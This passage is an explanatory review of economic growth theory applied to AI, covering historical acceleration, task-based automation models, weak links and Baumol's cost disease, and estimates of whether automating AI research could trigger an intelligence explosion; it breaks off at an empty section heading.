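The model's forecasts have a mixed record. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but output actually grew 37-fold. With the values in the table, it predicts output growth of about 5% a year between 2000 and 2019, well above the actual rate.

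The Industrial Revolution may have been a single event, with causes that won't recur. Roodman's three high results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern. Kremer's tests for a break in 1800 are less clear. He finds none in his full sample, but can find one if he stops at 1960. He suggests that research may have become more productive around 1800, or that a group of related inventions arrived together.

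### How much do we know about ancient output?

Telling whether past growth followed a smooth curve or a few jumps requires good figures for the distant past, which don't exist. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six long-run population datasets and calls the method behind all of them "educated guess-work".

The population guesses differ widely. For 4000 BC, Kremer's main source gives 7 million people and another gives 86.5 million. For the year 1, his sources range from 133 million to 300 million. Kremer uses 170 million, which makes growth faster after the year 1 than before it. With 300 million, and still assuming 4 million in 10,000 BC, growth slows from 0.043% a year before the year 1 to 0.035% a year between then and 1500. The gradual acceleration within the farming era would then disappear, and the pattern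 would be closer to Hanson's steps.

Kremer replies that random errors in the population estimates should make it harder to find his pattern, in which larger populations grow faster. If an estimate is too low, growth from that date to the next looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. He also finds the pattern in three other datasets, though one has only five growth periods. But his argument about random errors doesn't cover guesses based on a historian's general picture of the past, because the errors in those guesses aren't random.

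Figures for ancient output are no better, since they are mostly the same population guesses multiplied by an assumed income. Hanson's source is a series by the economist Brad DeLong, who infers income per person from the rate of population growth. The three studies are therefore not independent evidence of acceleration. In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had written a formal model of this kind concedes that the data may be too poor for the mathematics to add much to a verbal argument.

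The dispute is over how growth sped up. It doesn't cast doubt on the main fact that growth is many times faster today than it was in ancient times.

### What history implies for this century

For the next decade or two, the record of steady growth since 1870 is the better guide. Its data are recent and much more reliable, which is why Davidson also gives it more weight for short-range forecasts. Growth of 2% a year would make income per person a little over four times as high by 2100. But steady growth since 1870 doesn't rule out a change. Someone in 1700 had a much longer record of slow growth and would have been badly wrong to expect it to continue.

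The experts in a survey that Davidson describes mostly expected steady growth to continue. Their mean forecast for growth in world income per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and all of them thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. The organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000, but not the longer acceleration.

If Kremer's loop explains the acceleration, a date like 2047 has little support, because the loop stopped working more than a century ago. The theory instead suggests that growth could accelerate again if higher output again led to more researchers. How fast it accelerated would depend on φ and on how much of the work machines could do, both of which have to be estimated from modern data.

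If history is a series of jumps, another one is possible, but two jumps are too few to predict its date or speed. If the Industrial Revolution was unique, the past provides almost no evidence about whether AI could cause a similar change. Davidson would not rule out growth of 30% a year by 2100, but he would not confidently expect it from the historical trends alone. He also considers stagnation highly plausible as population growth slows.

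## How much can automation raise growth while some tasks still need people?

AI could restart the old loop between output and research only if machines replaced people very widely. For now, machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and this may stay true for decades. Economists study this mix with task models, in which making output requires many separate tasks, such as ploughing a field or checking an invoice, each done by either people or machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines.

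### Why a century of automation left growth steady

In an early task model, published by Joseph Zeira in 1998, people do every task until someone invents a machine for it, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks is exactly 1. The production function is the same as in the Solow example, except that capital's exponent, α, is the share of tasks that machines do. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017 draft of a chapter published in 2019) shows that output per worker in this model grows at TFP growth divided by 1−α. With TFP growth of 1.3% a year, output per worker grows by 2% when machines do a third of the tasks, 2.6% when they do half and 3.9% when they do two thirds.

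Under this model, growth should have risen throughout the twentieth century as machines took over more tasks, but it didn't. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo addressed this by letting researchers in the model invent new tasks for people as well as automate old ones. If both happen at the same pace, the share of tasks done by machines and the growth rate stay constant.

Aghion and colleagues built a model in which growth is steady without new tasks. They set σ below 1, so that every task is essential, and let machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. If x is 1%, people still do 37% of the tasks after a century and 13% after two.

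Each year, the same workers concentrate on 1% fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets 1% more labour and fewer tasks can hold output back. Together, these effects make labour more effective by x/(1−σ) a year, which is 2% if σ is 0.5. Growth gradually approaches this rate and stays there, even though neither people nor machines get better at any single task. This kind of automation has the same effect as adding workers, which is the form of progress that Uzawa's theorem requires for balanced growth.

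In 1967, the economist William Baumol explained why growth doesn't speed up as the automated part of an economy expands while some tasks still need people. When some industries improve quickly, their products become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Industries that improve slowly, such as nursing or teaching, then make up more of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In the model by Aghion and his co-authors, machines keep taking over new tasks while the tasks they already do become a smaller share of spending, and these two effects roughly cancel out. They conclude that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

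If machines take over tasks too fast relative to the rate of saving, the balance breaks down and capital alone ends up driving growth.

### Estimates from small improvements

Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, used a theorem that Charles Hulten proved in 1978 to estimate how much AI would add to growth over ten years. In an efficient economy, a small improvement in one activity raises TFP by the size of the improvement times the activity's share of total costs. If an activity accounts for 5% of costs and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.5%. The calculation doesn't depend on how the activity connects to the rest of the economy, because firms have already allocated workers and machines about as well as they can, and moving a few of them barely changes output.

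Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and that using it would be profitable within ten years in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Two early studies, one of professional writers and one of customer-support agents, suggested that AI saves 27% of labour costs on average. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so AI would cut their total cost by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a TFP gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. He then argued for a lower figure, because the studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

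Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, used Acemoglu's method but disputed his inputs. Their central estimate, which Jones and Tonetti cite alongside his, was that AI would raise growth by 0.7 percentage points a year, within a range of 0.07 to 1.24. A result ten times Acemoglu's doesn't require extreme assumptions. For example, if AI could affect 60% of tasks, were profitable to use in half of them and saved 40% of labour costs there, the same multiplication would give a gain of about 7% over ten years.

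Both estimates rest on studies of AI systems from 2023 or earlier, and the systems have improved a great deal since. Jones notes that Claude Opus 4.5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in late 2025, did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. Acemoglu's figure of 23% came from a study of computer vision, the software that recognises objects in images. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the same technology, taking into account that a large firm can spread the cost of training a system over more work. It projects that 23% of firms, with 60% of all employees, will have automated with it by 2035. (The two 23% figures match by coincidence, since one counts tasks and the other firms.)

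Larger savings on individual tasks don't necessarily raise output proportionally. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied programmers who use AI. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan summary, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Hulten's theorem holds only for small improvements, so a change this large needs a different calculation.

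### Infinite productivity at some tasks

Suppose a journey has three legs that take an hour each. If one leg becomes instantaneous, the journey takes two hours instead of three, so a driver can make 50% more trips. The other two legs now limit the number of trips. An essential task that limits output in this way is called a weak link.

The general version starts from a production function with two groups of tasks:

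1/Y^q = a₁/Y₁^q + a₂/Y₂^q, where q = (1−σ)/σ

Y₁ is the output of the tasks that AI will take over, Y₂ is the output of all other tasks, and a₁ and a₂ are fixed weights. In competitive markets, each term's share of the right-hand side equals its tasks' share of total costs. The first group's share is s.

Now let AI become infinitely productive at the first group. Y₁ becomes infinite, so its term disappears and the right-hand side shrinks to 1−s of its old size. Y^q therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1−s), and output itself is multiplied by

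(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, q is 1 and the economy behaves like the journey. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which accounts for about 2% of American output, and to cognitive work, which they assume accounts for one third, or half of labour's share.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
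| Cognitive work (s = 1/3) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

These gains happen only once. If the 19% gain arrived over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth during that decade. If it arrived over thirty years, it would add 0.6 points. In both cases, growth would then return to its old rate.

The same production function also applies to finite improvements, such as the one in programming. With σ at 0.5, making coders 2.8 times as productive raises releases by 30% if coding was 36% of the cost of a release and testing, design and deciding what to build made up the rest. (The right-hand side shrinks to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of its old size, and 1/0.77 is 1.3.) So weak links could explain the gap that Demirer and his co-authors found. It could also be that programmers haven't adjusted to the new tools yet, or that some of the extra code isn't worth releasing.

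### What happens to the people who used to do those tasks?

The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, but if AI did all cognitive work, accountants and analysts would presumably do other work. If all the workers and equipment from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, and are as productive there as the workers and equipment already in use, the output of the remaining tasks rises by a factor of 1/(1−s). Total output then rises by a further factor of 1/(1−s), so the exponent becomes 1/(1−σ) instead of σ/(1−σ).

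If workers can move freely to the tasks that still need people, the gain from automating cognitive work rises from 19% to 78% with σ at 0.3, and from 50% to 125% with σ at 0.5. The actual gain probably lies between the figures with and without movement, since an accountant who becomes an electrician may do the job poorly for at least the first few years. But the small gains in the table depend on the assumption that nobody moves, as well as on weak links.

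The same caution applies to a more recent calculation by Jones, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) from an essay published that summer. In it, replacing all cognitive labour raises output by 19%. The table also includes a 19% figure, but this calculation assumes cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs instead of a third, and its result fits a σ of 0.2. If all the freed workers moved without any loss, output would rise by 138%.

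### How weak are the links?

The results depend heavily on σ, and researchers have little direct evidence on it. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. A review of these studies put the average at 0.3, while two more recent studies found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. All of these estimates should be too high for σ between tasks, because when labour becomes expensive, firms also give some tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are.

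Jones and Tonetti also point to spending on computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and businesses use computers for far more things. Yet the share of American business income that pays for computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. If extra computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have kept rising as computing got cheaper.

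This is good evidence that σ has been below 1. It is weaker evidence on whether σ is 0.2 or 0.6, and for cognitive work the gain is 11% at 0.2 and 84% at 0.6. σ may also change as automation spreads. In *AI and Scale*, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI starts above 1 and later falls below it. The tasks that still need people would then limit the gains from early automation less than a constant σ below 1 implies, and the gains from later automation more.

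### When machines can do everything

If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up 95% of costs, output would rise to 3.6 times its original level, according to the weak-link formula with σ = 0.3. If all workers also moved to the tasks that make up the other 5%, output would reach 72 times its original level. But growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at those remaining tasks, because nothing else would limit output. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5% a year.

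If machines also do the last 5% of tasks, output becomes proportional to capital, and capital no longer runs into diminishing returns. In the Solow example, where capital grows by 3% a year, output grows by 7% at first if machines also become 4% more productive each year. Better machines produce more output per unit of capital, and people save a fixed share of that output, so capital grows faster too. After 25 years, output is growing by about 20% a year, and the rate keeps rising. This is a Type I explosion, and it happens even if AI does no research.

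Automating the last few tasks matters more for long-run growth than automating all the others. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

### How much of past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti first measured how fast machines have taken over tasks since 1950 so they could forecast when machines might take over the last ones. The figures below come from version 0.4 of their paper, dated 29 March 2026.

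In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine becomes cheaper than a person. On the day of the switch the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to TFP. The benefit comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. TFP growth is then the sum of two parts:

- the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus all other sources of TFP growth
- capital's share of income, times the machines' lead (how much faster machines improve than people)

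To separate them, Jones and Tonetti use the relationship that gave steady growth in Aghion and his co-authors' model. In American private business, labour became 2.3% more effective each year. Machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which by itself would have made labour 1.7/(1−0.3) = 2.4% more effective. That leaves −0.1% for people getting better and everything else. Machines must therefore account for all of the 1.2% annual growth in TFP, and since capital's share was about 35%, they must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

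The underlying statistics already take out the effect of more schooling, which helps explain why the result for people is close to zero. Jones and Tonetti guess that a graduate today is not much better at writing essays without a computer than a graduate was in 1950.

They then calculated how much TFP growth would have been lost if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. In private business, the loss would have been at least 87%. In 1950, machines did about a third of all tasks, and improving them would have brought smaller and smaller gains because the other two thirds would have limited output.

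| Sector and starting year | TFP growth (% a year) | Human tasks automated (% a year) | Machines' lead (points a year) | TFP growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, 1987 | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade, 1987 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50% |
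| Software, 1987 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50% |

The last two columns are lower bounds, valid only if the tasks that machines take over next need at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines.

### Asking a chatbot when tasks became automated

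No statistical agency records when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches sources and writes reports. For each sector, it listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed in 1950 and still exist today. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. The average for private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which gives the rate of 1.7% a year.

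Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. In their robustness check, if the true automation rate in private business was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Nearly all TFP growth would then have come from people getting better and from other sources, and the paper's main historical finding would be wrong. The figure for software falls to −1.0.

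Changing σ has a smaller effect. With σ at 0.1, private business would have lost at least 57% of its TFP growth without further automation. With σ at 0.5, it would have lost 134%, so TFP would have fallen.

### Two futures

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add research. A fixed share of output goes to research, which produces ideas. Ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Since research uses ordinary output, automating production automates research too. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2, so ideas get harder to find at about the rate that Bloom and his colleagues estimated.

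The model is run with two sets of numbers. The first matches private business as a whole and assumes AI continues past trends. The second assumes the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines' productivity grew 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people's. Each set has three possible long-run outcomes: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3% of tasks, or the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

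In the March version, the private-business numbers give the slow path described earlier, with growth of 2.5% in 2075. The three endings are indistinguishable for 75 years. Later, growth explodes if machines do everything and falls to about 0.5% if people keep 3% of tasks. The paper also reports income per person in 2060 as 13% above its old trend. Both figures imply slow acceleration, but they are hard to reconcile, because an accelerating path that gains 13% on trend in forty years should pass 2.5% growth before 2060.

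With the computer numbers, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The explosion described earlier follows before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, twice the usual American rate, so it was ahead of the real economy from the start. It is more useful as an illustration of what very fast automation could do than as a forecast of when growth will rise.

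The numbers have changed with each version:

| Version | σ | Private-business numbers: income above trend in 2060 | Computer numbers: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides, 9 January 2026 | 0.5 | 19% | not included |
| Paper, 29 March 2026 | 0.3 | 13% | 9.6% |
| Slides, 1 May 2026 | not stated | 15% | 13.0% |

The first row comes from the slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). The last comes from a talk by Jones and assumes that his charts mark the same years as those in the March paper. The historical finding also changed. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarises a seminar on 12 February at which Jones and Tonetti still attributed around half of past growth to automation. Bayesian Investor's July blog post, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), describes what seems to be a newer version of the paper, with σ at 0.2 and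 growth of 13% by 2040. A lower σ slows growth in this model, so some other input must have changed too.

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts for the next few decades hardly changed between January and March, but their long-run forecast went from explosive growth to growth that eventually settles at 19% a year. The difference comes from a number that summarises the feedback in their model and works like r, the returns to research effort. When it is above 1, growth explodes even without population growth. For the economy as a whole, it was 1.40 in January and 0.95 in March.

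### Could the remaining tasks stop mattering?

The model has a fixed list of tasks, each of which people have always had to do somehow. Inventions only add new ways of doing them. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Jones and Tonetti chose this approach partly because a new essential task would be another weak link in their model and could reduce output.

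But firms can also reorganise work so that they no longer need a task at all. Electrification is the usual example. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, cites the economic historian Paul David's account of how slowly American manufacturers rebuilt their factories around the electric motor. The transition wasn't complete until the 1940s. This history supports Jones and Tonetti on timing, because most of the gains had to wait for new buildings and new ways of working. It gives less support to the assumption of a fixed list of tasks, because designing factories for electric motors changed the tasks as well as the machines.

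Bayesian Investor argues that some human tasks will remain but won't limit growth. Caring for dementia patients may always need people, he suggests, but an industrial empire can expand without it. That is true of the output of steel or solar panels, but less clear for GDP, which counts what people pay for. If people still want human nurses when everything else is nearly free, then under Baumol's cost disease nursing would make up a large part of spending, and growth in measured output would be slow again.

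The model also assumes that either a person or a machine does each task, never both together. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that people often use AI to help with tasks they still do themselves. If AI makes an electrician twice as fast, it strengthens a weak link without replacing the electrician. In the task model, this change would have to appear as people improving faster, but Jones and Tonetti fix that rate of improvement at 0.5% a year.

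Coey, writing before the March version, also objects that ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas the most valuable inventions are those that relieve a bottleneck, so researchers have good reason to work on the weak links. AI might also make past ideas easier to find and combine, changing how research works and raising φ. These objections are reasonable, but Coey offers them as ideas for extending the model. He doesn't calculate how much faster growth would be, and he concedes that "It takes a model to beat a model".

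### How fast will machines take over the rest?

The biggest disagreement is about speed. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case he attributes to Jones and Tonetti. He accepts their equations and thinks that, with his own assumptions, they would produce his forecast. The most important assumption is that robots will match typical human workers at general physical labour by around 2030. He thinks the slower simulation implies that this won't happen until the 2040s or later.

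He discounts the historical trend because, he argues, AI systems used to learn one task at a time and can now transfer what they learn to other tasks. The data behind the paper end between 2017 and 2023, so they would barely show such a change. That is a fair criticism of any forecast that extends an old trend. His own date for robots has less support, because he mostly extrapolates from rapid progress on cognitive tests and asserts that physical work will follow. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after driverless vehicles completed a desert race in 2005.

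A rough formula in the March paper shows how much the speed matters. It puts the feedback number at

(0.5 + 1.43x)/3

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 1.43 is 1/(1−σ) and 3 is the economy's initial growth rate in percent. At 4% a year, the rate in the computer industry, the feedback number is 2, far into the explosive range. It crosses 1 when x is about 1.75%. ChatGPT's estimate for the whole economy since 1950 is 1.7%, so an error of a few per cent in that estimate would be enough to change whether the model eventually explodes.

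## Could AI that does AI research set off an intelligence explosion?

The feedback loop in Jones and Tonetti's model runs through the whole economy, so it is slowed by the time it takes to introduce new machines and ways of working. AI research could have a faster loop, because a company can use a better AI model for research almost as soon as training ends.

I. J. Good described this kind of loop in 1965, in a passage that Ord quotes. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could then design a still better one, and Good concluded that human intelligence would be left far behind.

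The argument leaves out how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose that each generation of machines does research twice as fast as the one before. If each improvement takes three times as much research as the previous one, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down even though the machines keep getting better. If each improvement takes only one and a half times as much research, it takes three quarters as long, and progress speeds up.

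Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for this loop, argued in 2013 that the key issue was the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence an AI would gain by using its existing intelligence for research. The returns to research effort, r, are one way to measure this.

### From r to a tenfold speed-up

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply the three-regime test to AI software. In their model, A is the quality of the software and E is the effective amount of research labour. They assume AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays fixed. If better software halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same computers can run twice as many of them, so E grows in proportion to A. They assume E also grows in proportion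 to A when better software makes AI researchers more capable instead of reducing the computing power they need, though they call this assumption potentially questionable.

As before, progress accelerates if r is above 1. They take their estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill compared past progress in three subfields of AI with growth in the number of people publishing papers in each. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals were wide: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for the third subfield. The last two intervals include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

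Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and φ is −0.01, which makes r about 1.4 and the feedback strength (Φ) 1.39. Chan and colleagues start the clock on the day of full automation, with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, as it has recently. They then work out how long it takes for progress to become ten times as fast:

1. After each doubling of software quality, the next doubling takes about twice as much research (2^1.01). But the workforce has also doubled, and it gets 2.6 times as much done (2^1.40). The next doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the last.
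2. For progress to be ten times as fast, a doubling has to take a tenth as long. That happens after about 8.5 doublings, since 0.76^8.5 is about 0.1.
3. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, so the 17 months as a whole would bring only about twice the usual progress. At today's pace, the same nine doublings would take a little over three years.

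The value of λ deserves some suspicion. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas growth models usually assume that λ is at most 1. With a smaller λ and a larger φ, the same r gives a slower acceleration:

| λ | φ | r | Months until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | −0.01 | 1.4 | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 23 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.4 | 44 |

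The calculation also leaves out any jump on the first day. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. Dividing the first figure by the second, Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models.

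For a company with 2,000 human researchers, that would be a ten-thousandfold increase. With λ at 1.40, the equation implies that progress would immediately become 400,000 times as fast. That figure isn't believable, which suggests that the equation can't describe such large changes in research effort. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

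Other estimates of r don't settle the question either. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), put it between 1 and 4. The lowest central estimate in Tadepalli's compilation is 0.83, for computer chess. All of these estimates may be too high, because they come from years when computing power was also growing fast, and some of the progress credited to software may have come from hardware. Or they may be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training run.

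### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is today, while people and AI do research together. They break it into three links. Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model with the same computing power. The more capable model adds to the company's research effort, and the extra research produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates on its own if the product of three elasticities is above 1:

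r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI models. Models trained with more computing power score higher, by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in its natural logarithm, or about 7 points for each tripling. They assume that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the score as much as a 1% increase in computing power, which is about 0.065 points.

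One analysis sets r, the number of times the efficiency of algorithms doubles when research inputs double, at 1. By one estimate, that efficiency has tripled each year, while the leading companies' research staff and computing power for experiments have each grown about threefold a year.

With r at 1, every 1% improvement in algorithms has to raise research effort by at least 1% to keep the loop going. A 1% improvement adds 0.065 points to the index, so a one-point gain has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so under this model, Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

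Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect with a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

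The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and people's work is only one of the inputs to research. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4% per point over 16 points. But an average over the whole period hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues believe each point is worth more now than before.

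The 15% threshold is no more certain. In another estimate they list, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three times. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, so a 9% effect would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would lower r and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

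These results don't contradict those of Chan and colleagues, who assume full automation. In their model, research effort rises in proportion to software quality, so the last two elasticities multiply to 1. In the rough calculation for today, they multiply to about 0.6 (0.09 × 6.5). Combining these two values with each paper's r gives four possible strengths for the loop:

| | r = 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | r = 1.4 (Chan and colleagues) |
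|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution today | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Full automation | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Today's loop is too weak with either value of r. Chan and colleagues cite the other paper on this point and agree that AI hasn't yet reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are getting close. With full automation, progress would continue at a steady rate if r is 1 and accelerate if r is 1.4.

### What do AI companies report about their own research?

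How soon the feedback loop could strengthen depends partly on how much of the research AI takes over. Almost all the evidence on that share comes from the AI companies themselves.

Anthropic has published the most on this question. It says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

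The broadest figure is the share of research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. According to Anthropic, this rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The company divided its work on AI models into 378 categories, weighted each category by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Outsiders can't check the result because Anthropic published only the totals.

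More code doesn't necessarily mean faster research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests of AI models can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

Companies also choose what information to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these releases patchy and finds the existing evidence insufficient to forecast where automated AI research is heading. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and four co-authors, suggests tracking how researchers use their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital. Some of the most useful numbers are still missing. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, could have estimated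 AI's effect on research effort from what companies spend on running AI researchers, but they found no public data on this.

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "We are not there yet" on full automation of AI research, and that it isn't inevitable. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article, reports that the company considers it most likely that software engineering will keep speeding up while people stay in control of the research.

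### More AI researchers, or better ones?

The models so far measure AI research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks, as Jones and Tonetti do for the economy, and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power, and it includes doing the same task better. In his model, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

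If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit research output. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, if AI researchers are unlimited and people move to the tasks that still need them, total research output rises about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. If Anthropic's 26% measured the share of tasks AI can do, that company's research output could reach only about twice what it would be without AI.

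If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks but has only the same amount of computing power to do them with. Every newly automated task takes computing power away from the others. The effective number of AI researchers stays the same, while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

Tadepalli calculates a separate version of r for each kind of progress. For efficiency, he estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the research staff of leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the logarithms of these factors is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

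He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work it couldn't do before. He attributes just under half of this progress to software and the rest to computing power, which gives a capability return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

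Anthropic's figures suggest slower progress in capability. The share of work that still needed closer human involvement fell from 99% in March to 74% in August, a drop of about a quarter. On Tadepalli's trend, it would have fallen by about two thirds in those five months. The measures differ, since a company may not hand over a task as soon as AI can do it. But METR's tests are also not a representative sample of what AI researchers do, so the 3.45 could easily be too high.

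Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, varying all his inputs across the published estimates. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1, though he stresses that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. His more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all his other inputs combined.

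Ord draws a similar distinction, but he regards models in which only efficiency improves as a lower bound on what might happen, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. He calls the result of these models a "labour explosion", since it produces more AI researchers without making them more intelligent. His lower-bound argument applies to models in which AI already does research as well as people. Tadepalli's weak links matter before AI reaches that level, while some tasks still need a person.

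### What could slow the loop down?

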